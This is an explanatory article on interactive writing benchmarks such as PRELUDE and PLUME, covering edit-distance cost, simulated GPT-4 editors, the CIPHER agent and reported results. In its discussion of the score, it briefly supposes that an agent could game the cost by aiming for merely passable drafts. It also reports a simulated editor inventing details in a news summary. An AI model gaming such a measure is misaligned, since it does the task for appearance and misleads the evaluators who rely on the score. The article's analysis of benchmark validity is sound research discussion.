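# Simulated editing users and edit-distance cost in interactive writing benchmarks

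## How a benchmark turns user edits into a cost

An interactive writing benchmark tests a writing assistant by having it draft a series of texts for the same user, who edits each one. The assistant's score is the total amount of editing across all rounds, so lower is better. An assistant that learns how the user likes texts written should need fewer corrections as the rounds go by. Researchers usually have a language model play the user and give it a short description of a style to edit towards. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced the first such benchmark, PRELUDE, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, and later studies have kept much of their notation.

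### The protocol

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea in their conference slides with a user who asks an assistant to summarize an article on farming. The assistant returns a prose paragraph saying that farming means growing crops and rearing animals, that it began thousands of years ago, probably in the Fertile Crescent, and that it let the human population grow. The user breaks the paragraph into three bullet points and trims the wording, so that "It began" becomes "Originated". The request didn't mention bullet points, so the edit is the assistant's only evidence that the user prefers them. If the next request is about an article on irrigation, an assistant that has learned this preference will start with bullets, and the user will have less to edit.

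Call the assistant under test the agent, and number the rounds $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The user and the surrounding software supply a context $x_t$. It holds the request and the article or notes, and in a real product it might also hold what is on the screen or in the user's calendar.
2. The agent writes a draft $y_t$.
3. The user edits the draft into $y'_t$. If the user changes nothing, $y'_t = y_t$.
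4. The agent receives a cost $c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$, the edit distance between the draft and its edited version.

The agent aims to minimize the cumulative cost $\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$. It keeps the earlier contexts, drafts and edited texts, so by round 50 it has 49 corrections to learn from.

Every round here serves as both training and test, whereas most tests in machine learning score only a separate test phase. The agent can learn from the user's edit in each round, but that edit also adds to its cumulative cost. The total therefore reflects both how well an agent ends up writing and how fast it gets there. Suppose one agent's drafts need 100 tokens of editing a round for 50 rounds and 20 a round for the next 150, while another's need 40 a round throughout. Both agents finish 200 rounds with a cumulative cost of 8,000, but only the first has improved, and it would be the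 better choice for someone who needs an assistant for the next year. A plot of cost against rounds shows this difference, so it is more useful than the total alone.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, put a further stage in front of round one, in which the agent can study a log of old drafts and their edits, from the same user or from other people. They also describe the user more formally, as an unknown probability distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$ over edited texts. The same draft in the same context may get different edits on different days, and its expected cost is the average over them:

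$$c(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x, y)}\left[\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')\right].$$

The cost depends on both the draft and the user, so the same draft can have a different cost for a different user. Misra and colleagues also point out that one edit carries three kinds of feedback. An agent can treat the edited text as a model answer, treat the pair of texts as evidence that the user prefers the edited one, or treat the distance between them as a number to reduce. None of the three includes the user's reasons, so when the farming summary came back shorter and with bullets, the agent had to guess which of those changes would carry over to the next article.

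Calling $c_t$ a cost rests on an assumption. Misra and colleagues explicitly assume that users edit because the draft is deficient, and that more editing means a more deficient draft. Gao and colleagues take a larger distance to mean that the user has spent more effort. Both readings are plausible for ordinary cases, but neither follows from how the distance is calculated.

### Edit distance

$\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is usually Levenshtein distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

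A user might change "farming began thousands of years ago", from the farming summary, to "• farming began long ago". If the units are words and the bullet mark counts as a word, the draft has six words and the edited version has five. The first can be turned into the second with four operations: inserting the bullet, substituting "long" for "thousands", deleting "of", and deleting "years".

To be sure that no shorter route exists, one works up from the beginnings of the two texts. Let $D(i, j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the draft and the first $j$ words of the edited version. Then $D(i, 0) = i$ (delete everything), $D(0, j) = j$ (insert everything), and otherwise

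$$D(i, j) = \min\{\,D(i-1, j) + 1,\;\; D(i, j-1) + 1,\;\; D(i-1, j-1) + s\,\},$$

where $s$ is 0 if word $i$ of the draft equals word $j$ of the edited version and 1 if it doesn't. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. Filling in the values row by row gives:

| | (nothing) | • | farming | began | long | ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
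| farming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| began | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| thousands | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| of | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ago | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The cell for "thousands" and "long", for instance, could come from a deletion (2 + 1), an insertion (2 + 1) or a substitution (1 + 1), so it holds the smallest total, 2. The bottom right cell, which compares the two whole texts, holds 4, so the route above was the shortest.

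Two bounds hold for any pair of texts. Writing $|y|$ for the length of $y$,

$$\big|\,|y| - |y'|\,\big| \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y') \;\le\; \max(|y|, |y'|).$$

The lower bound holds because each insertion or deletion changes the length by 1 and a substitution doesn't change it. The upper bound holds because one can always substitute words one by one up to the length of the shorter text, then insert or delete the rest. In the example, the bounds are 1 and 6. If a user wants 60 words and the agent writes 200, the cost is at least 140, however well the agent chose its words. If the user replaces a 200-word draft with another 200 words, the cost is at most 200, whether the draft had the wrong tone or summarized the wrong article.

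Since the ceiling rises with length, a few very long texts can dominate a cumulative cost. Gao and colleagues give this as their reason for also reporting the normalized edit distance, which divides by the length of the longer text:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')}{\max(|y|, |y'|)}.$$

This ratio lies between 0 and 1 because of the upper bound. It is 4/6, or about 0.67, in the farming example, while the same four changes in a 200-word text would give 0.02. A drawback of normalizing is that averaging these ratios gives a two-line email as much weight as a full page.

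The benchmarks usually measure edits in tokens, which are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks into which a language model's software splits a text before processing it. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so raw costs from studies that use different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable.

The software computes the edit distance from the two finished texts, not from a record of the user's typing, so it counts the fewest edits that would turn one into the other, which need not be the edits the user made. Every token counts equally, whether it is a comma or the name of the email's recipient. Levenshtein distance also has no operation for moving a passage, so a sentence moved from the end of a summary to the beginning normally counts as deleted in one place and inserted in the other.

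### Why a language model plays the user

A simulated editor is a language model prompted to play a user who edits drafts to fit a given style. The obvious reasons to use one are cost and speed. Gröner and Chiou (2026) write in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* that such simulations could make research drastically cheaper and faster if they led to the same findings as experiments with people. The protocol is especially labour-intensive because the same user must edit many drafts, then repeat the process for every agent in the comparison.

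People are also least suited to that repetition, because someone who has edited the farming summary for one agent already has a finished version in mind when the second agent's draft arrives. A simulated editor can start afresh each time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, all agents in a run with the same random seed receive the same contexts in the same order, so a difference in cost can't come from one agent getting easier articles.

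The third advantage of a simulated editor is that researchers have a written description of its intended preferences to check against, which they would not have for a real person. This short description of the style the user likes, called the hidden preference profile, is given to the simulated editor but not to the agent. It may be as brief as "bullet points", or it may combine several wishes (bullet points, informal, with emojis) and vary with the occasion, so that the user writes informally to family and formally to a colleague. Hiding the profile is meant to imitate real use, because Gao and colleagues argue that people often leave their preferences out of a request and may not be fully aware of them. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of coding assistants, uses a similar arrangement. Its agents see only the simulated user's feedback, not the user profiles, the labels of the rules in them, or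 the simulator's internal reasoning.

Many simulated editors begin with an acceptance check, a yes/no question about whether the draft already suits the user. If the answer is yes, the editor makes no edits and the cost for that round is zero.

Even an agent that knew the profile perfectly might not get the cost down to zero, because its underlying model may be bad at writing in the requested style, and the editor may make changes unrelated to the profile. Researchers therefore run an oracle agent, which receives the hidden preference profile at the start. Its cumulative cost serves as the reference for the best attainable score, although another agent could do better by some other means. The benchmark would be broken if knowing the profile didn't give the oracle agent a lower cost than an agent that ignores all edits.

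Edit distance doesn't directly measure whether the agent has understood the user. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) treats inferring the preference well and leaving the user little to edit as separate goals. An agent can state the right preference and still write clumsily. When an agent puts its guess into words ("this user likes short bullet points"), researchers can score the guess separately, and they do so with two tools that they also use on the drafts.

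One is the language-model judge, which rates a text or a preference description on a fixed scale. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues have a judge rate how similar the inferred description is to the true one on a five-point scale. For drafts, they split the true profile into its components, have the judge rate each from −2 ("clearly contradicts") to +2 ("clearly exhibits"), and take the mean. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who wanted a substitute for slow and expensive human ratings. They also warned that judges have biases, including favoring long answers and possibly favoring their own output. The second bias would be a problem if the same model writes, edits and rates the drafts.

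The other tool, BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), is designed to compare texts by meaning, while older measures compare wording. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token's context, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". For each token in either text, the method finds the most similar token in the other, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average of these similarities over the reference text's tokens is the recall $R$, the average over the other text's tokens is the precision $P$, and the usual final score is $F = 2PR/(P + R)$.

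An example from the BERTScore paper shows how the metric differs from edit distance. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, and "people like visiting places abroad" doesn't. Both are three word-level edits from the reference, and dividing by the length of the longer sentence makes the second candidate closer (3/5 against 3/4). BERTScore's vectors are meant to capture that "imported" is near "foreign" in meaning.

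### Three questions about the score

Whether an agent's low cumulative cost is good for people who write with assistants depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

Simulator validity is the degree to which findings from simulations carry over to real people, and Gröner and Chiou raise the concern that they may not. The simulated editor doesn't have to match anyone's edits word for word. If it cuts twice as much as people would but the agents still rank in the same order, the benchmark can show which agent is better, but not how much editing an agent saves.

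An agent could lower its score without learning anything about the user, even if the simulated editor were perfectly lifelike. People accept drafts that are merely passable, so a lifelike editor would too, and the agent could get a low score by aiming for passable drafts. Making the score impossible to game wouldn't make the editor lifelike, either. The agent might have to learn the hidden preference profile thoroughly while the editor applied that profile in a way no human writer would.

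It is unclear whether the edit-distance cost measures editing effort, meaning the time, keystrokes and thought a person puts in, or satisfaction, meaning how well the person says a draft suits them or how useful they say the assistant is. Deleting a long paragraph takes a second but may add a hundred tokens to the agent's cost, while correcting one date may take ten minutes of checking and add only one or two. A user may leave an email untouched because it is just right, or because the email doesn't matter much. Settling the question requires evidence about people and their own edits. Even if that evidence showed that edit distance tracks effort or satisfaction, the simulated user's edits might still look nothing like a person's. The agent might also game the measure, since distance could track effort well across the drafts that assistants write today but stop doing so once an agent has spent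 hundreds of rounds looking for drafts that keep the distance small.

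## The PRELUDE benchmark, its simulated editor and its results

Gao and colleagues presented PRELUDE ("preference learning from user's direct edits") at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The benchmark consists of two writing tasks in which GPT-4 plays the user. The same paper introduced CIPHER, an agent that keeps a written record of what the user seems to like. The researchers also asked a few people to edit drafts, but all their results in this section come from the simulated editor.

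### Two tasks and nine hidden profiles

The agent summarizes documents in one task and turns notes into emails in the other, with 200 rounds per task. The documents to summarize are news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia pages, abstracts of scientific papers, and movie reviews, with 40 from each source. The notes for emails are personal problems described on Reddit, peer reviews, tweets about papers, and summaries of papers, with 50 from each source. In both tasks, documents from different sources arrive in mixed order.

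Each source has its own hidden preference profile. For news articles it is "targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive", and Gao and colleagues imagine a user who wants to introduce political news to kids. For Wikipedia pages it is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", to suit someone taking notes. An email about a personal problem goes to a friend, so its profile is "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The other six profiles include one for a tweet that promotes a paper with emojis and "skillful foreshadowing", and one for a structured, respectful report to one's superiors.

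The simulated editor has access to each document's source, but the agent sees only the document. The agent therefore has to work out both what kind of text it is and what the user wants done with that kind of text. An agent that has correctly learned to tell news stories as fairy tales will do badly if it does the same to a Wikipedia page. This is a sensible thing to test because real users also want different styles on different occasions. However, a high edit-distance cost may mean either that the agent misunderstood the preference or that it understood the preference but applied it to the wrong documents.

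### The two prompts behind the editor

GPT-4 plays the user in two steps.

1. In the acceptance check, GPT-4 receives the article, the agent's summary and the hidden profile. The prompt asks whether the summary is good for a person who would love that style, and requests a yes or a no.
2. After a no, GPT-4 receives the summary and the profile again, with the instruction "Please revise the above summary of an article to meet your style". Its answer becomes the edited text.

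The email prompts follow the same pattern, with notes in place of the article.

Gao and colleagues added the first step because GPT-4 always made changes when they asked it to edit directly, even if the draft already fitted the profile. Without this check, even a perfect draft would have had a nonzero edit distance in every round. GPT-4o did the same in a simplified version of PRELUDE built by Gröner and Chiou. When they skipped the check, the model rephrased summaries that already suited their audience, and the differences between agents shrank. An editor that rewrites everything makes good and bad drafts harder to tell apart, so the check makes the benchmark much more usable.

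It also makes the cost change abruptly. A draft that meets four of a profile's five preferences may pass at zero cost, or fail and go through a full revision. The second prompt doesn't ask GPT-4 to change as little as possible or to keep sentences that are already fine. People who edit a draft for their own use have a reason to stop early, since each further change takes them time, but GPT-4 can rewrite the whole draft as easily as it can change three words.

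The second prompt also leaves out the article or notes. GPT-4 has the source when it decides whether to accept a draft, but that decision is about style. When it rewrites the draft, it has only the agent's text, so it can't look up the right date if the agent got a battle's date wrong, or restore the article's main point if the agent left it out. The cost therefore barely measures accuracy, which is one of the main things a person would check in a summary.

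In one of the paper's sample edits, however, the simulated editor, GPT-4, made up details. The agent had summarized a news report about a diamond robbery in New York in which the store owner's elderly father was injured. GPT-4 turned the summary into a children's story that begins "Once upon a time in the big, bustling city of New York", in which the robbers tiptoe into the store and hurt the old man accidentally. The summary mentions neither the tiptoeing nor an accident, and GPT-4 did not have the article. An agent that learns from such edits would learn good storytelling, but it would also learn to add false details to its reporting.

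### How CIPHER works

CIPHER leaves the underlying model, GPT-4, unchanged. It learns only by storing short phrases about the user's taste and adding them to later prompts.

1. A smaller language model, MPNET or BERT, turns the new document into a vector. CIPHER looks for the $k$ earlier documents whose vectors are most similar to it by cosine similarity, with $k$ set to 1 or 5.
2. It fetches the phrase stored with each of those documents. If there are several, GPT-4 merges them into one short phrase with the preferences that come up most.
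3. GPT-4 writes the draft, with this phrase in its prompt. In round one there is no history, so the phrase is empty.
4. The simulated editor accepts or rewrites the draft, and CIPHER receives the result and the cost.
5. If the cost is above a small tolerance $\delta$, GPT-4 compares the draft with the edited text and infers a new phrase about the user's general writing preferences. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the phrase from step 2.
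6. CIPHER stores the phrase together with the document's vector.

Without the exception in step 5, GPT-4 would have to explain nonexistent edits whenever the user left a draft unchanged. It would conclude that the user has no preferences, even though the agent had just satisfied them.

Suppose the document in round 60 is a Wikipedia page about a province of the Dominican Republic. The five most similar earlier documents might be four other Wikipedia pages and a news article about the Caribbean. Four of the stored phrases mention bullet points and one mentions fairy tales, so the merged phrase will probably keep the bullet points and drop the fairy tales. Retrieving five documents instead of one thus gives some protection against a bad match.

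Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with five other ways of using or not using the edits, and with an oracle agent. All of them run on GPT-4.

- *No learning* ignores the edits.
- *Explore-then-exploit* drafts five texts without learning, infers one phrase from those edits, and uses it for the remaining 195 rounds.
- *Continual* infers one phrase from all past edits, and updates it every round.
- *ICL-edit* retrieves drafts and edited versions of five similar documents and puts them in the prompt as examples, without describing the preference. (ICL is in-context learning.)
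- *CoT-edit* retrieves the same kind of examples, but has to put the preference into words before it writes. (CoT is chain of thought.)

Explore-then-exploit and Continual apply the same phrase to every kind of document, so the phrase can't be right for all of them. ICL-edit and CoT-edit can adapt to the document, but they need long prompts. On summaries, ICL-edit processed about 800,000 tokens over 200 rounds, compared with 300,000 for CIPHER with five retrieved phrases and 150,000 for the agent that doesn't learn.

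### What the drafts cost

The table gives the cumulative cost over 200 rounds, as a mean and standard deviation across three runs with different documents. The per-round columns show that mean divided by 200. For agents that retrieve earlier documents, the name gives how many they use and which model computes the vectors.

| Agent | Summaries, total | Per round | Emails, total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
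| No learning | 48,269 ± 957 | 241 | 31,103 ± 900 | 156 |
| Explore-then-exploit | 65,218 ± 17,466 | 326 | 24,562 ± 1,022 | 123 |
| Continual | 57,915 ± 2,210 | 290 | 26,852 ± 1,464 | 134 |
| ICL-edit-5-MPNET | 38,560 ± 1,044 | 193 | 32,405 ± 1,307 | 162 |
| ICL-edit-5-BERT | 39,734 ± 1,929 | 199 | 30,949 ± 3,250 | 155 |
| CoT-edit-5-MPNET | 40,747 ± 1,874 | 204 | 24,292 ± 3,503 | 121 |
| CoT-edit-5-BERT | 41,088 ± 1,846 | 205 | 24,301 ± 1,382 | 122 |
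| CIPHER-1-MPNET | 33,926 ± 4,000 | 170 | 10,781 ± 1,711 | 54 |
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 32,974 ± 195 | 165 | 10,058 ± 1,709 | 50 |
| CIPHER-1-BERT | 37,637 ± 3,025 | 188 | 12,634 ± 4,868 | 63 |
| CIPHER-5-BERT | 35,811 ± 3,384 | 179 | 8,391 ± 3,038 | 42 |
| Oracle | 6,573 ± 1,451 | 33 | 1,851 ± 243 | 9 |

In the paper's headline results, the best CIPHER version cut the cost by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails compared with not learning. Compared with the strongest rival on each task, the reductions are about 14% and 65%. On emails, all four CIPHER versions have a much lower cost than every other method except the oracle. The lead on summaries is less secure, because the difference between CIPHER-1-BERT and ICL-edit-5-MPNET is smaller than their spreads. The best version also differs between the tasks, and three runs are too few to tell whether BERT or MPNET is the better choice.

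CIPHER, a method designed for the benchmark, closed 78% of the gap between no learning and the oracle on emails, but only 37% on summaries. On summaries, it therefore missed most of what an agent could gain by knowing the profiles.

Two of the learning agents did worse on summaries than the agent that ignored all edits. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single phrase pushes the model towards one style more strongly than its default would, which increases the edit distance whenever that style is wrong. This explanation seems right to me for the size of the effect, and it also explains why explore-then-exploit has by far the largest spread in the table.

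 Its only phrase depends on which five documents happen to come first, and it then has 195 rounds in which to be wrong.

The oracle's low cost shows that having the profile helps, as it must for the benchmark to work, but it is weaker evidence that the oracle writes well. GPT-4 writes the drafts and, as the editor, accepts or rewrites them, with the same profile in both prompts. A draft that passes as "skillful foreshadowing" therefore meets GPT-4's standard for it, which other readers may not share.

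On summaries, the agent that doesn't learn produced about 44,000 tokens of output in 200 rounds, or 220 per summary, and its cost averaged 241 per round. The editor therefore made more token changes per round, on average, than there were tokens in the average draft, even counting any rounds in which it accepted the draft unchanged. Since edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, some of the edited versions must have been longer than the drafts, although three of the five summary profiles include "brief" or "concise".

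Judging by the sample edits, the simulated editor mostly rewrites summaries rather than touching them up. The robbery report became a fairy tale, and an account of a neighbor's cat became a second-person story that begins with an invitation to imagine a quaint neighborhood. An editor could also reach an edit cost of 241 by keeping the whole draft and doubling its length, but the samples don't show this. Emails are edited less heavily. The drafts average 400 tokens and have an edit cost of 156, or 39% of their length.

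PRELUDE can therefore show that one method beats another for this editor, but not how much work CIPHER would save a person. CIPHER reduced editing by 76 tokens per summary compared with no learning, but a person would save that much only if they would otherwise have rewritten nearly every summary in full.

### What CIPHER learned

A falling cost is more convincing if the agent's description of the user is also right. Gao and colleagues measure this with preference accuracy. If $f_t$ is the phrase used in round $t$, $d_t$ the document's true source, and $F(d)$ the profile for source $d$, the accuracy is

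$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left\{ d_t = \arg\max_{d}\, \text{BERTScore}\big(f_t, F(d)\big) \right\}.$$

Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the agent's preference phrase is closer to the right profile than to any other source's profile. Guessing would give 20% on summaries and 25% on emails. The four versions of CIPHER reached 48% to 57% on summaries and 36% to 49% on emails, while the other agents that put preferences into words scored 22% to 30%.

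So CIPHER learned something about the profiles, but among its four versions, higher accuracy didn't reliably come with lower edit cost. CIPHER-1-BERT had the highest accuracy on both tasks and also the highest cost of the four. CIPHER-5-BERT had the lowest email cost and the lowest email accuracy. These differences are small relative to the spreads, and the accuracy measure is crude, since a phrase counts as fully correct if the right profile is the nearest one, even if the phrase misses most of it.

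The stored phrases show more clearly what CIPHER-5-MPNET learned. For Wikipedia pages, it had found the bullet points by round 19. It took much longer to find the question-and-answer style for movie reviews. In round 12 it had only a "straightforward, clear, and concise" style, and the question-and-answer format appears in the sample from round 123. For paper abstracts, it had found emojis by round 20, but it had also added bullet points, which aren't in that profile and were still there in round 193. This may be partly because, in step 5 of the algorithm, CIPHER stores the phrase behind a draft again whenever the editor accepts the draft, including any parts of the phrase that didn't help.

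Gao and colleagues examined this version's failures on summaries by hand. The most common problem was inferring a preference from a single edit. CIPHER often missed "brief" or "short sentences", even though it picked up "concise", and it had trouble with subtler preferences such as "immersive", "inquisitive" and "invoke personal reflection". It also often failed to notice that the user had switched to the second person. Merging retrieved phrases tended to make them too general. If some included "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged phrase often left out the second person. Retrieval worked reasonably well on summaries, with 76% of the retrieved documents coming from the right source, but it sometimes failed for Wikipedia pages on topics that also come up in news articles or movie reviews.

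The share of CIPHER's drafts that the simulated user left unedited rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. Gao and colleagues conclude that CIPHER improved because its drafts in general needed less editing, not just because more of them passed the acceptance check. That is plausible, because a Wikipedia summary that already has bullet points needs less rewriting even if it fails the check. But they plot the share only for CIPHER, so it isn't clear how many more of its drafts passed than those of an agent that didn't learn.

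The second is the normalized edit distance, which fell notably for all versions of CIPHER on summaries. On emails, the researchers report that it fell notably only for CIPHER-5-MPNET, not for CIPHER-5-BERT, which had the lowest total. The evidence that CIPHER kept improving with experience is therefore weaker on emails, the task where its advantage looks largest.

### Reruns with other models

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran both tasks in 2025 with GPT-4o as the user. They told every agent which source each document came from, so the agents only had to learn the user's preferences. On summaries, the average edit distance was 108 without learning, 34 for CIPHER with five retrieved phrases, and 1 for the oracle. CIPHER closed 69% of the gap to the oracle, compared with 37% in the original study. Knowing the source probably accounts for part of the improvement, though the change of models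 may also have helped. Their method, PROSE, which keeps revising its description of the user until its drafts resemble the user's text, reduced the distance to 9.

On emails, the average cost was 48 without learning, between 12 and 14 for CIPHER and PROSE, and 1 for the oracle. Oddly, CIPHER with one retrieved phrase was closest to the right profile only 3% of the time, even though its cost was a quarter of the cost without learning. An agent with an empty description had an accuracy of 25%. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that the email profiles overlap too much for the accuracy measure to distinguish them, one of several criticisms they make of PRELUDE's profiles.

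In 2026, Misra and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PRELUDE, replaced GPT-4 with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from 2025, as the editor and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the agent. Instead of testing CIPHER, they trained the agent on 20,000 simulated edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails, then ran 200 rounds. *Imitation* trains the agent to reproduce the edited texts, and *preference training* trains it to favor each edited text over the draft. *Joint training* does both at once, while *switching* keeps all three trained models and chooses one each round based on the edit-distance cost of their drafts so far. In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B did the editing, and the agent received no further training.

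The table gives the average cost per round divided by the length of the draft, with the spread over three runs. Values can exceed 1 because the divisor is the draft's length, not the length of the longer of the draft and the edited version.

| Agent | Summaries, Qwen edits | Summaries, Llama edits | Emails, Qwen edits | Emails, Llama edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.01 |
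| Imitation | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.02 |
| Preference training | 1.08 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Joint training | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.03 |
| Switching | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |

The first row suggests that GPT-4 isn't the only model that rewrites heavily when it acts as the editor. With Qwen as editor, the edit distance was 95% of the length of the untrained agent's summaries and 51% of the length of its emails. With GPT-4, the ratios calculated above were 110% and 39%. The studies count tokens differently, so these ratios are only roughly comparable, but in both studies the editor rewrites most of a summary and much less of an email.

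These results also depend on how thoroughly the editor applied the profile during training. The agents in the table learned from an editor that applied all of it every time. Misra and colleagues repeated the training with an editor that applied only a random part of the profile in each edit, which is perhaps closer to how a busy person edits. On summaries, with Qwen as the test editor, the cost of imitation then rose from 0.54 to 0.93, about the same as without training. Joint training remained more effective, with a cost of 0.36.

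Swapping Qwen for Llama as the editor lowered every agent's edit-distance cost, by 6% to 30% across both kinds of training. The ranking on summaries in the table stayed the same. On emails, joint training had been practically level with preference training but moved clearly ahead, and switching overtook imitation. How much editing an agent appears to need thus depends partly on the model that does the editing, though large differences between agents remained after the swap.

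## Later simulation studies and their tests of the cost

Researchers write the hidden preference profile themselves, so they can check whether agents that know more of it get lower edit-distance costs, which would be hard to check with a real person. PRELUDE's original results don't settle this, because the four versions of CIPHER differed too little to show a pattern. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested it directly by deciding in advance how much of the profile each agent knew.

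### Agents that know part of the profile

The agents in this test did not have to learn preferences. For each kind of document, the researchers split the profile into its separate preferences and gave each possible subset to a different agent. The Wikipedia profile has three preferences (bullet points, parallel structure, brief), so it has eight subsets, from none to all three. Each agent did its writing task with five random seeds. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between the quality of the agents' preference descriptions and that of their drafts. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. If edit distance works as intended, its correlation with description quality should be strongly negative, because agents with better descriptions should leave less to edit.

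They did this on PRELUDE, on a version of PRELUDE whose simulated user writes each text from scratch instead of editing the agent's draft, and on their own benchmark, PLUME. The user in PLUME also writes from scratch but has different profiles.

The table shows how three measures of a draft correlate with preference similarity, which is GPT-4o's rating of how closely the agent's description matches the true profile. The component score is GPT-4o's mean rating of the draft across the profile's preferences, from −2 to +2. The figures cover summaries and emails together.

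| Measure of the draft | PRELUDE | PRELUDE, user writes from scratch | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Normalized edit distance | −0.42 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| Component score | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Preference similarity accounts for about 15% of the variation in edit distance (a correlation of −0.39) and 53% of the variation in component scores (a correlation of 0.73).

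In PRELUDE, the only setting where Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues have the user edit anything, the correlations for edit distance and the component score are nearly equal in strength, and dividing edit distance by text length removes the remaining difference. The component score did somewhat better on summaries (0.54 against −0.46), but edit distance did better on emails (−0.26 against 0.18). Their conclusion that edit distance consistently has the weakest correlation and the component score the strongest is therefore too strong for PRELUDE.

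In the other two settings, the edit distance is between the agent's draft and a text the user wrote without seeing the draft. Two writers who summarize the same article in the same style will choose different words, so this distance tends to be large even when the agent has learned the profile well. The figures of −0.20 and −0.11 are a good reason not to compare independently written texts by edit distance, but much weaker evidence about a user's edits to a draft.

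The acceptance check also makes the PRELUDE figure harder to interpret, because it builds a language model's judgment into the edit-distance cost. The researchers didn't test a version with edits but no check, so the correlation of −0.39 could come mostly from the yes/no answers, with the distances adding little.

The test also leaves out false preferences, because each agent has only a subset of the true ones. CIPHER did infer false preferences, for instance that paper abstracts should have bullet points. Including such errors might make edit distance look better or worse than it does here. If the researchers pooled all agents, profiles with more preferences also count for more. PRELUDE's profile for news articles has six preferences and therefore 64 subsets, while the one for movie reviews has one preference and therefore two subsets.

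### What PLUME changes

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed PLUME to answer three criticisms of PRELUDE, the first being that edit distance is noisy. They had GPT-4o summarize an encyclopedia article on hot dogs three times, twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. The two haikus were 17 tokens apart, but the first haiku was 16 tokens from the sentence, so the text in the wrong style was the closer match by edit distance. The component score was 2 for both haikus and −2 for the sentence.

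The example shows the same problem as the PLUME correlation and has the same limitation. In PRELUDE, a user who wanted haikus would probably accept either haiku at zero cost and rewrite the sentence, so the benchmark would handle this case correctly. Users don't edit in PLUME, so it uses the component score instead.

Their next criticism is that the yes/no check hides partial success, so an agent gains nothing by improving once its drafts pass. Their rerun of PRELUDE contains good evidence for this, although they don't present it that way. On emails, CIPHER with one retrieved phrase closed 77% of the gap between no learning and the oracle agent when measured by edit distance, but only 25% when measured by component score. For PROSE, their own method, the figures were 72% and 34%. The agents therefore look much closer to solving the email task when judged by cost than by component score. The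 email costs varied widely between seeds, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. On summaries, both measures put all six agents in the same order.

Another drawback of editing is that the draft influences the user's final text. In another hot dog example, the agent has wrongly concluded that the user likes questions and answers, so it writes four questions with short answers. The user actually wants a text for young children. GPT-4o, playing the user, keeps all four questions and makes the wording more childlike ("a yummy snack"). When it writes for children without seeing the draft, it produces two paragraphs with no questions. The edit cost is therefore lower than it should be for this mistake, and the questions kept in the edited text appear to confirm the agent's wrong conclusion.

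Gröner and Chiou think this influence is plausibly stronger in people than in simulated editors. They also object to the alternative of having users write summaries from scratch for an assistant to learn from, because this would probably make the assistant worse to use.

In PLUME, the agent and the user each do the task on their own, and the agent then compares the two texts. This removes the check and the draft's influence on the user, and it gives the agent something to learn from in every round. But while PLUME can show how well a draft matches a style, it can't show how much work the draft would leave for the user, which is what edit-distance cost was supposed to measure.

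The last criticism concerns PRELUDE's profiles. Some of their preferences are vague ("skillful foreshadowing"), and others describe what a language model does anyway ("clear"). Four of the five summary profiles ask for some form of brevity. One profile has six preferences and another has one. In PLUME, every profile has four preferences that follow a common pattern, overlap as little as possible and differ from what the model does by default. For Wikipedia pages, PLUME's simulated user wants rhymes, modern slang, semicolons wherever possible, and the style of a screenplay.

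These profiles allow agents' scores to differ much more. In PRELUDE's email task, an agent that knew nothing about the user had a component score of 0.86, compared with 1.57 for the oracle. In PLUME's email task, with GPT-4o as the agent, the scores were −0.88 and 1.97. *PREDICT* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reports a similar contrast, with a gap of 0.62 between the two agents in PRELUDE's emails and 2.91 in PLUME's.

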